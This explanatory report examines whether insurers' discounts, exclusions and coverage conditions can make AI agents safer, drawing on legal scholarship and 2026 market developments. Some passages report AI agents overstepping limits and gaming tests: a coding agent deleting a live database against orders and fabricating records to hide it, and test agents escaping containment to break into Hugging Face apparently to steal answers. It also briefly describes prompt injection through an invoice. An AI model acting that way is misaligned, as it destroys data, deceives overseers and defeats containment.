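# Can insurance requirements make AI agents safer?

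## The argument that insurance can make AI agents safer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps towards it, and acts through software tools with limited or no human oversight. Companies use agents to place orders, move money and change software, and some of the agents' mistakes are expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss.

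Engineers can guard against such accidents with technical measures or procedures, called safeguards. A person can approve each high-stakes step. A sandbox, which is a closed computing environment, can keep the agent away from systems it shouldn't access. Logs can record what the agent did, so that someone can find the fault afterwards. All of these cost money, and human approval also slows the agent down, which makes it less useful.

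Some insurers, scholars and policymakers hope that insurance will push companies to adopt safeguards. Insurers would charge careful firms less and require certain precautions, and some proposals would legally require firms to buy insurance. People also hoped that cyber insurance would improve computer security, but its critics say it mostly hasn't.

### A payment to the wrong account

A bookkeeping firm that uses an agent to pay invoices for client companies is a deployer, an organisation that puts an agent to work in its own operations or services. The firm probably bought the agent from an agent developer, a company that builds an agent product on top of an AI model, as Cursor does for programming and Harvey for legal work. The developer probably pays to use a model from a model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which trains and supplies general-purpose models. One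 company can play two or all three of these roles.

One afternoon the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends $500,000 of a client's money to the wrong account, and the bank cannot get it back. The client still owes its supplier, so it demands the money from the bookkeeping firm. It is unclear whether the firm can recover the loss from the developer or the provider. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026) lists who is liable for such losses among the questions companies are still trying to answer.

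Liability insurance covers what a policyholder must pay to others it has harmed. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of repairing ledgers the agent has corrupted. The firm pays the insurer a premium. In return, the insurer pays claims up to a maximum, called the limit, after the firm has paid the first part of the loss, called the deductible. With a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $25,000, the firm here pays $25,000 of the $500,000 loss and the insurer pays the remaining $475,000.

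Before any of that, the insurer underwrites the policy, deciding whether to cover the firm, on what terms and at what price. The terms may include a coverage condition, which is something the firm must do or have in place for the insurer to issue the policy or to pay. For example, a person might have to approve every transfer above $50,000. The firm may also have coverage that nobody thought about. If its ordinary professional liability policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name, insurers call this silent coverage. With explicit coverage, the policy names AI losses and the insurer charges for them.

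Invented figures can illustrate the incentives. Suppose a mistake of this size has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size, is $10,000 a year. A human approval step would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $2,500, but would cost $5,000 a year in staff time. An uninsured firm that knows these numbers installs the step, because spending $5,000 reduces its expected losses by $7,500.

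If that firm buys a policy with the same premium whatever precautions it takes, it risks losing only the deductible. The approval step then saves the firm 1.5% of $25,000, or $375 a year, which doesn't justify spending $5,000. Economists call this moral hazard: a policyholder has less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. The insurer can address this by charging a lower premium to firms that have the approval step. The step saves the insurer 1.5% of $475,000, or $7,125. If the insurer passes all of that on, the firm again saves $7,500 in total and has a financial reason to keep the step.

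Perfect pricing gives the firm the same incentive it had without insurance. Insurance can make the agent safer than that only if the firm would have chosen badly when uninsured. It might not have known the 2% figure, might have been too confident that it would avoid such an error, or might have had less than $500,000 to lose.

### Seven premises

The argument that insurance will make agents safer depends on a series of linked claims about the bookkeeping firm, its insurer and the companies behind its agent.

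1. Insurers cover the harm that agents do, on terms the insurers set. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no terms to offer, and one that covers them silently has never set any.
2. Those terms are strong enough to change a decision. A $500 discount will not buy a $5,000 approval step.
3. The terms reach whoever can change the agent's design. The bookkeeping firm can add an approver, but only the developer can rebuild the way the agent matches suppliers to accounts, and only the provider can retrain the model.
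4. Insurers can verify safeguards. The firm may say that a person approves large transfers, and the insurer needs some means of finding out whether that is so.
5. Insurers can tell what each safeguard is worth, and have reason to charge accordingly. Someone has to know that approval cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5% and not to 1.9%, and competition must not make it easier to ignore the difference.
6. The safeguards that firms adopt reduce harm and not only claims. A clerk who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day may satisfy the policy and catch nothing. A contract clause that leaves the client to bear the loss cuts claims very well, and the money is still gone.
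7. The gain exceeds the care lost through moral hazard.

If all seven premises hold, agents do less harm with insurance than they would without it. A premise can hold for some agents and fail for others, and most of the premises are matters of degree. If each premise held in four cases out of five and they were independent, all seven would hold together in about one case in five. The real odds are probably better because the premises are not independent. For example, an insurer that can inspect an approval step is also better placed to learn how much that step helps. Even so, a good defence of two or three premises does not establish the others.

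The facts behind a premise can also change after an insurer has written its terms. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports that the insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing, because human safeguards lose their effect. An approval step worth $7,125 to the insurer at ten payments a day may be worth much less at ten thousand.

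The AI policy researcher Cristian Trout argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that even crude premiums, based only on things like company size and scale of deployment, restrain risky activity because they rise with the amount of it. This argument doesn't require verification (premise 4) or knowing what a safeguard is worth (premise 5). But such premiums reduce risk by having the agent pay fewer invoices, each of which is as risky as before.

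### The older dispute over regulation by insurance

Law professors were debating most of these premises well before AI agents were sold. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) compares insurers with government agencies and courts as regulators of safety, and concludes that insurers can and sometimes do perform better. Agencies are not paid by results and often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, while courts see only what the parties bring to them. An insurer has large claims databases and its own money at risk, and it can win customers by finding precautions that cost less than they save in premiums.

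Pricing also gives firms a choice that a rule does not. An agency has to decide whether every firm must have an approval step, while an insurer can price the step and let each firm decide whether it is worth having. In the condensed version that the Cato Institute published, Ben-Shahar and Logue add an example that avoids the problem with the arithmetic above. Lojack is a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars, and because thieves cannot tell which cars carry one, it protects other people's cars too. Owners gain nothing from protecting their neighbours' cars, so too few buy it. An insurer with many policyholders does gain, so it has more reason than an uninsured owner to want the precaution, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for it.

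Insurers have other tools, which Baker and Swedloff sort into seven kinds in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, including contract design, loss prevention services, research and claims management. Some are used only after an accident. For example, an insurer can accept a firm's application answers without checking them, investigate them only if a claim comes in, and cancel the policy if it relied on a materially false answer. This is much cheaper than inspecting every firm, and a bookkeeping firm that knows about it will be more reluctant to claim an approval step it doesn't have.

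Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that nearly all of this only offsets a problem that insurance itself creates. Insurance weakens the policyholder's incentive to take care. Deductibles and risk-based premiums restore some of that incentive, but they argued that this should not be called loss prevention. The $7,125 discount works in the same way. Abraham and Schwarcz doubted that insurers often achieve the harder goal of reducing risk below what it would be without insurance. They also worried that activists and lawmakers had begun to propose compulsory insurance as an answer to police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and AI, where regulation had failed.

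The two sides partly answer different questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare them with a world without insurance. An insurer could outperform an overstretched agency and still leave its policyholders no more careful than uninsured firms. The two sides disagree less than it seems on the second comparison, since Ben-Shahar and Logue grant that some insurance does create moral hazard and disregard for safety. Trout (2025) collects both sides' examples in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and treats it as undisputed that insurers sometimes reduce harm despite moral hazard, an outcome he calls a net regulatory effect. The open questions are how often that happens, how large the effect is and what causes it.

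*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers have a collective interest in keeping risk high, because they sell protection against it, and that they could lobby to keep it high. This objection seems weaker than the one about damage control. Any single insurer profits from each accident it prevents while a policy is running, so the interest in high risk prevails only if insurers act together.

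### Who expects what from insurance for AI agents

Trout makes the most developed case in favour. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and stands to gain if companies and lawmakers agree with him. He discloses this and says he finished the research for the 2025 article before joining, without the company's money. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a more popular piece he wrote with AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, presents the fire insurance of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia as the model. He mainly argues that AI companies are poorly placed to judge their own risks because they are racing for market share, they are young and overconfident, and competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research they pay for. Insurers are not in that race, and the law requires them to hold capital against rare disasters.

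Trout's own theory gives much less reason for optimism about the bookkeeping firm. In the 2025 article, he finds that insurers can add little where losses are small or the victims are customers, because the risk of losing customers already gives firms much of the incentive to be careful. He sees the most potential for insurers to help with catastrophes that harm third parties. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about everyday agents. They want insurers to test agents directly and base prices on the results, so that safer deployments cost less to insure. The group includes people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, though not all of them necessarily endorse every claim. They describe the good outcome as possible and say explicitly that they are not predicting it.

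Schwarcz, the co-author of the 2022 reply, has since extended his doubts to AI with the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they list agents that transfer funds incorrectly among the risks that insurers will struggle to model. They make an exception for self-driving car crashes, which happen in public and may be frequent enough for insurers to gather data on. They deny premises 4, 5 and 6 for most agents, based on what happened in cyber insurance. They expect that insurers will be unable to assess the safeguards, will not know which ones work, and will end up helping clients limit their liability rather than their risk. They would prefer a law requiring companies to report risks and incidents.

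Others take a middle position and think the answer depends on the law and on how the market is organised. Liability insurance can press a firm to be safer only to the extent that the firm is legally liable for harm. If the bookkeeping firm owes its client nothing for the lost $500,000, its liability insurer owes nothing either and has no reason to care about approval steps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) makes this point against a draft report by a California working group, which suggested that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. Trout partly agrees with the sceptics, since he does not expect the insurance market to make agents safer without help from policy.

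*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a lack of information is the main obstacle to making AI safer through insurance. Businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot show that they are insured, so an insurer's refusal to cover a company can act much like a ban. CSIS argues that insurers could use this power to improve how companies run AI if they had data on incidents, independent checks on safeguards and a government backstop for the largest losses. Without these, most insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". They are securing the right to exclude AI losses, and few have said which precautions would persuade them to cover those losses.

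## What insurers cover, exclude and leave unsaid about AI agents

The argument's first premise is that insurers cover the harm agents do, on terms the insurers set. In late 2026 this is true of only a small part of the market. Most existing coverage is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. Many insurers have secured the right to exclude these losses, and only a few sell explicit coverage.

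These three positions give an insurer different amounts of influence over the bookkeeping firm. Under silent coverage, the firm pays the same premium with or without an approval step. Under an exclusion, the insurer has nothing to offer in return for the step. Only explicit coverage lets an insurer require the step or give a discount for it.

An insurer that excludes AI losses can lose influence over the firm without the agent becoming less safe. Under silent coverage, the firm pays a flat premium, so the $5,000 approval step saves it only $375 a year. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the firm bears the whole loss and the step saves it $7,500. A firm that understands its risks and can pay for its mistakes may therefore take more care after an exclusion. But it has to know about the exclusion, because a firm that wrongly believes it is insured has little reason to be careful. In *Why your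 clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in November that most of their clients had not checked.

### Silent coverage

Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. This can only be a rough estimate, because insurers can't count agents they don't ask about. Aon and AIUC also stand to gain when companies buy explicit coverage. But other evidence also suggests that silent coverage is common. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on AI use when they underwrite. It also quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

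Much of the silent exposure is in cyber policies and in technology errors and omissions policies, which cover technology companies against claims that their products or services were faulty. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers used to handle AI implicitly through these policies. A cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and an errors and omissions policy could cover a software failure.

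Underwriters may also be too relaxed about the risk they have taken on. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, just under half of Lloyd's underwriters were satisfied with how their customers handle AI risk. In the other, by Deloitte, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the first survey asked about AI in general and the second about agents.

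Silent coverage also leaves it unclear what the firm has bought. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They argue that silent AI coverage raises a harder question than silent cyber coverage did, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose a fraudster does this in an invoice and the bookkeeping agent obeys. The firm's cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but the fraudster only sent a document to an agent that already had access.

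### The 2026 exclusion forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language that insurers use across the United States. In July 2025 it published a set of optional forms that exclude generative AI, and they took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three that apply to general liability policies:

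- CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition is broad enough to include agents as well as simple chatbots. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI.

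Insurers have filed AI exclusions quickly. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The count probably overstates how many insurers are involved, since an insurer that files in forty states can appear forty times. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests.

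A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but not every insurer will do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. More have probably adopted them since. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that brokers were urging businesses to check their coverage, and in November Lucas described exclusions spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies.

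The ISO general liability forms would not affect the bookkeeping firm's claim, because general liability insurance covers injury and damage, and the client has lost money. They matter more for an agent that controls machinery or publishes something defamatory. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one that bars coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that this would let the insurer refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. If the firm's professional liability policy contained that wording, the firm would have to pay the $500,000 itself.

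Wording this broad also applies regardless of a business's safeguards. The main ISO form covers injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could still apply. Under a Berkley-style exclusion, a bookkeeping firm where a person checks every payment would lose the same coverage as one where nobody checks any.

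### Explicit coverage and what it asks for

A few insurers and specialist firms sell coverage that names AI losses. CSIS describes several of the products:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when an AI system performs worse than a level that the insurer and the customer agreed in advance.
- Armilla AI covers hallucinations (false output that the system presents as fact), underperformance and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million.
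- Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 that covers lawsuits against medium and large companies over their use of generative AI.
- AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million, the highest that Trout and colleagues found in July 2026.

Trout and colleagues say these limits are ten to a hundred times too small for the largest companies, and describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. A $25 million limit would be ample for the bookkeeping firm, but the firm might struggle to find a policy that fits. Testudo targets bigger companies. The insurer AXA XL sells an AI addition to its cyber policy only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, and the bookkeeping firm uses someone else's. CSIS suggests that insurers find it easier to cover a company that controls its model, because they can check how the company built and tested the model.

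A firm's best option may be an ordinary policy that explicitly covers AI. The specialist insurer CFC added such coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, including professional liability, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. But an insurer can name AI in a policy without requiring any safeguards. Cyber insurers told Reuters in August that they were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and QBE described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". If an insurer confirms that a policy covers AI but doesn't ask about the agent or adjust the premium, the customer is more certain of being covered but has no new reason to be careful.

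Some insurers do ask for more. CSIS says Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage, and Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. AIUC maintains a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, alongside its insurance business. According to Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, a company earns AIUC-1 certification only if its agent passes tests by outside evaluators, who repeat them every quarter. The standard also prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check whether an agent's sources support its answers.

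It is harder to find out whether insurers commonly require human approval, sandboxing or logging, because they rarely publish their policy wording. Leung and colleagues relied largely on marketing pages and other public statements, and they treat their count of explicit coverage as an upper bound. Most detailed lists of safeguards are recommendations to insurers. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask how much human oversight an agent has, what it can access and whether the company can roll back changes. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each system and whether written rules state what it must never do. It also says that insurers are starting to distinguish AI that people supervise from systems that run with little or no oversight. If that distinction begins to affect prices, the approval step could lower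 the bookkeeping firm's premium.

### Losses without an attacker

An agent can cause a loss using only the access its owner gave it, as the bookkeeping agent did when it paid the wrong supplier. The insurer Chubb gives brokers a sheet of questions to settle with their clients, including which policy pays when AI output causes a customer's loss. Chubb also warns on its risk management page that a single incident can involve several policies and that disputes arise over which applies.

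Professional liability insurance seems the best fit. It covers claims that a firm did its work badly, and sending a client's money to the wrong account is bad bookkeeping whether a person or an agent does it. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the firm has a good argument that the insurer should pay. General liability insurance doesn't fit, for the reason above. Crime insurance can cover lost money, but it is mainly meant for theft and fraud, and CSIS notes that most companies don't have it.

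Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server, according to Reuters. The bookkeeping agent did neither. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses from agents, but that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. In an example Reuters gives, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

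In a similar incident in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment, with their usual guardrails switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) notes that they also moved across several of OpenAI's systems on the way. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

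The incident raises separate insurance questions for the two companies. Hugging Face's own losses look like the easier case because, from its side, an outsider got in with stolen credentials, which is close to what cyber insurance exists for. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover the losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. However, Rosanes argues in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that Hugging Face's losses might not qualify, because most cyber policies require a human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. Coverage would depend on how Hugging Face's policy defines an intruder.

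Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, could also try to recover money from it. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked for $100 million in computing power for community defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide. A liability insurer would pay only if OpenAI were legally responsible, which is unsettled. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that Britain's 1990 computer misuse law may not fit a company that was only careless in containing its agents. Carelessness is easier to insure than crime, though, since liability policies commonly cover negligence and exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

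Coverage is least clear for OpenAI's own costs. Rosanes reports that the company paused training of its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, but here no outsider had attacked OpenAI. Its insurer could argue that the company started the agents itself and chose to pause. OpenAI could answer that the agents broke out of their containment and went where nobody had authorised them to go. CSIS adds that if a policy defines "user" as only an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does. Rosanes found no public disclosure of a claim by either company, so nobody outside them knows how their insurers would read these policies.

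A court may eventually settle such questions, but a ruling on who pays for an accident comes too late to prevent it. Insurance could have made the Hugging Face incident less likely only if an insurer had asked about OpenAI's test environment before the agents ran.

### Correction or retreat

Supporters of exclusions argue that an insurer has to know what it is covering before it can charge for it. Lam told Jergler that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". On this view, an insurer that can exclude AI from a general liability policy will keep selling the rest of the policy, and another insurer can cover AI separately. Trout and colleagues call the exclusions a healthy correction for this reason, and they cite a prediction by Munich Re's head of AI insurance that companies will want to buy back the coverage they have lost. Cyber insurance developed in roughly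 this way, with insurers excluding computer-related losses from ordinary policies while a separate market grew.

Companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms. Trades Coverage looked for an equivalent AI product for building contractors but found none among insurers whose forms state regulators review. CSIS points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and companies are adopting AI much faster than that. Even Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry", because an insurer that excludes AI losses stops learning from them.

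Brokers have a further objection to broad AI exclusions. In October, Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh said that AI is often an extension of an existing risk and will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging coverage, so they have an interest in keeping AI insurable. But Doyle also said that there had been very few claims so far, which makes it hard to show that such broad exclusions are necessary.

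Critics of exclusions often say that they slow the adoption of AI and remove a way to make it safer. A company that gives up on an agent because it can't get insurance may lose a useful tool, but it also avoids the agent's accidents. The safety complaint therefore applies to companies that use agents without insurance, particularly those that misjudge the risk or couldn't pay for the harm. An insurer could do the most to make these companies safer, but it can't if it excludes agents from coverage.

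Competition may limit how far exclusions spread. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects most kinds of business insurance to adopt some version of an AI exclusion. But she also told Jergler that insurers have reason to hesitate, because a policy that excludes something nearly every business uses is harder to sell. She said some may cover AI for an extra premium. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies and found that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for explicit coverage of generative AI, according to CSIS.

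## Discounts, coverage conditions and refusals

Even if an insurer explicitly covers agents, its terms may be too weak to change what a firm does. The argument's second premise is that the terms are strong enough. That depends on the tools the insurer uses, how much money is at stake and whether the firm can get easier terms elsewhere.

### The insurer's tools

Suppose an insurer wants a bookkeeping firm to have a person approve its AI agent's large payments. The insurer can encourage or require this in several ways, which differ in when they affect the firm and in what happens if nobody approves the payments.

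| Tool | When it affects the firm | What happens without the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | At purchase and renewal | The firm pays the full premium |
| Surcharge | At purchase and renewal | The firm pays extra on top of the standard premium |
| Deductible | After a loss | The firm pays the first part of each loss, as it would with approval, but has more losses |
| Lower limit for one kind of loss (a "sublimit") | After a loss | The insurer pays only part of a loss from an unapproved payment |
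| Condition checked at purchase | Before the policy starts | The insurer does not issue the policy |
| Duty that runs through the policy year | While the policy runs, though the insurer may check only after a loss | The insurer can refuse the claim |
| Refusal to insure or renew | Before the policy starts or when it ends | The firm finds another insurer, goes without cover or stops using the agent |
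| Advice | At any time | Nothing |

A discount and a surcharge can produce the same prices. Firms with approval pay $45,000 and firms without it pay $60,000, whether the insurer offers a 25% discount for approval on a $60,000 premium or adds a one-third surcharge for lacking it to a $45,000 premium.

Whether an insurer can refuse a claim may depend on whether a condition is checked only at purchase or is a continuing duty. Suppose the insurer asks in January whether a person approves large payments, and the firm truthfully says yes but removes the approver in March. The January answer was true when given, so unless the policy says more, the insurer probably has to pay for a mistaken payment in April. If the policy imposes a continuing duty to keep an approver, the insurer can refuse. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) cites an early study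 of cyber policies that excluded losses from a failure to maintain and upgrade security. But it also cites a 2017 study that found few exclusions prescribing security procedures. Most policies in that study excluded "dishonest acts", which include deceiving the insurer.

If the firm had no approver in January and said it did, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy. Rescission treats the policy as if it never existed, so the insurer returns the premium and pays no claims, even for losses that had nothing to do with approval. The insurer generally has to show the false answer was material, meaning the truth would have changed its decision to insure or the price. Refusing a single claim for breach of a duty is milder, because the policy stays in force.

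Refusing to renew is a crude measure, but an insurer can combine it with advice. Trout and colleagues propose auditing each firm twice, with the insurer helping it fix any problems from the first audit before the second. A firm that fixed them would keep its terms, and one that didn't would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

Advice alone can help a firm that doesn't know about a precaution, but not one that knows about it and has decided not to pay for it. Insurers also have limited reason to invest in good advice. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), points out that competitors can copy an insurer's safety code, policyholders may resent it, and the insurer may become liable for what it recommended.

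### When a discount pays for the safeguard

A larger bookkeeping firm might have an invoice-paying agent with a 4% chance each year of causing a client a $1 million loss. Human approval of large payments would cut the chance to 1% and cost $20,000 a year. The expected annual loss would fall from $40,000 to $10,000, so the firm would spend $20,000 to prevent $30,000 of expected harm.

Suppose a policy covers the whole loss, and the insurer pays out 60% of its premiums in claims, with the rest going to expenses and profit. The insurer would charge about $66,667 without the approval step ($40,000 divided by 0.6) and $16,667 with it ($10,000 divided by 0.6). The firm would adopt the step because spending $20,000 on it saves $50,000 in premiums.

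The $50,000 saving is larger than the harm prevented because this calculation assumes that the insurer's expenses and profit shrink along with its claims. In practice, some expenses, such as processing the application, stay the same. If neither expenses nor profit shrank, the firm would save $30,000, which would still be enough.

Now suppose the insurer offers only a 25% discount. The approval step would save the firm $16,667 on the premium but cost $20,000, so the firm would be $3,333 worse off and wouldn't adopt it. The discount would have to be at least 30% to cover the cost.

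An insurer that knew these figures would have reason to offer more than 25%. Without approval, it collects $66,667 and has $26,667 left after expected claims. With a 35% discount, the firm would adopt approval, and the insurer would collect $43,333 and have $33,333 left. Any discount between 30% and 45% would make both of them better off. An insurer might still offer too small a discount, such as 25%, because it can't verify that the firm will keep using approval or doesn't know how much approval reduces claims. Premises 4 and 5 cover these two problems.

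A sublimit can solve part of this problem. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million if a person approved the mistaken payment, but only $250,000 if nobody did. Without approval, the firm would bear $750,000 of a $1 million loss, or $30,000 a year in expectation, so spending $20,000 on the approval step is worthwhile. The insurer's expected claims are $10,000 a year either way, because it has a 4% chance of paying $250,000 without approval and a 1% chance of paying $1 million with it. The insurer can therefore charge every firm $16,667 without asking about safeguards, and needs to find out only after a loss whether someone approved that payment. But the client may not get all its money back if the firm can't pay its $750,000 share.

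### How large real discounts are

Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. In the invoice example, a 25% discount is too small to pay for the approval step, but a 40% discount would save the firm $26,667, which is enough.

One source for the cyber figure is Panda and colleagues, who collected 26 pricing schemes that insurers had filed with California regulators. In the scheme they used as an example, the largest discount was 25%, and the underwriter decided the exact amount. This supports 25% as a maximum, but it doesn't show what a typical firm receives. The filings are at least seven years old, and the example concerns firewalls, whereas Trout and colleagues have newer safeguards in mind, such as multi-factor authentication.

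The value of a percentage discount also depends on the premium. In Panda and colleagues' example, an information company with $40 million in revenue pays $3,630 a year for $1 million of data breach cover, so the largest discount is about $908. Panda and colleagues put the cost of operating a firewall at $2,960, so the discount pays for less than a third of it.

The paper's own figures make a larger discount hard to justify. A breach has a 1.5% chance of happening each year and a median cost of $170,000, which gives an expected annual loss of $2,550. The firewall cuts this by 80%, or $2,040, which is less than the firewall costs. The true benefit is probably higher, because a few breaches cost far more than the median and a firewall also protects the company from losses the policy doesn't cover. But a company of this size would almost certainly run a firewall anyway, in which case the discount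 rewards it for something it was already doing.

Trout and colleagues take the nuclear figure from *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023), which examines premiums and safety measures at American nuclear plants. They call it a difference in premiums, so it may combine credits for well-run plants with charges for badly run ones. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how such credits and charges work in liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, compares each reactor's operating history with those of all the reactors it insures, then applies a credit or a charge. The history includes radioactive releases, abnormal events and the reactor's record with regulators.

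However, Arceneaux and colleagues report that a reactor's size and location affect its premium the most, ahead of its operating history, and an owner can't do much about either once the reactor is built. They also say that ANI's pricing relies mainly on underwriters' judgment, because there have been too few accidents to calculate from. The largest discounts in both cyber and nuclear insurance therefore depend on someone's opinion of how safe the policyholder is.

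Nuclear insurance involves larger sums than cyber insurance. The average liability premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000 in 2019, so a 40% difference would be worth about $395,000 a year if it applied to this premium. But ANI puts about 75% of each premium in a reserve for claims, and after ten years it refunds part of that reserve based on the whole industry's record. It refunded 70% of the premiums paid in 2008. If a plant with a higher premium gets a proportionally higher refund, the $395,000 difference eventually shrinks to about $118,000, ignoring interest. Either sum is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

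Gudgel presents evidence that premiums and nuclear safety are related. Cheaper insurance may have led owners to run their plants more safely, or insurers may have charged less for plants that were already safe. We can't tell which from the size of a discount. An AI insurer that copied the 40% figure would still have to compare the resulting saving with the cost of each safeguard.

### The temptation to lie

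A discount for approval also gives firms a reason to claim they have it when they don't. Panda and colleagues interviewed nine British cyber underwriters. Eight used application forms that customers filled in themselves, and only one used on-site audits. The researchers then modelled an insurer that gives a discount to customers who say they have a safeguard, and that can investigate only after a claim. If it finds that the customer lied or was careless about maintaining the safeguard, it refuses to pay.

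Investigating a claim costs money, which is wasted if the customer was honest. In the model, the insurer therefore investigates only when enough customers are likely to lack the safeguard. If a claim is for $170,000 and investigating it costs $5,000, the insurer stops investigating once it believes that more than 97% of its customers have the safeguard. If investigating costs $100,000, the insurer stops at 41%. Above these thresholds, it pays every claim without checking, so customers without the safeguard can take the discount without risking a refused claim.

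Panda and colleagues knew of only one case in which a cyber insurer had refused to pay because the customer's security fell short of what the contract required. They concluded that most cyber insurers probably never audited claims, though some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

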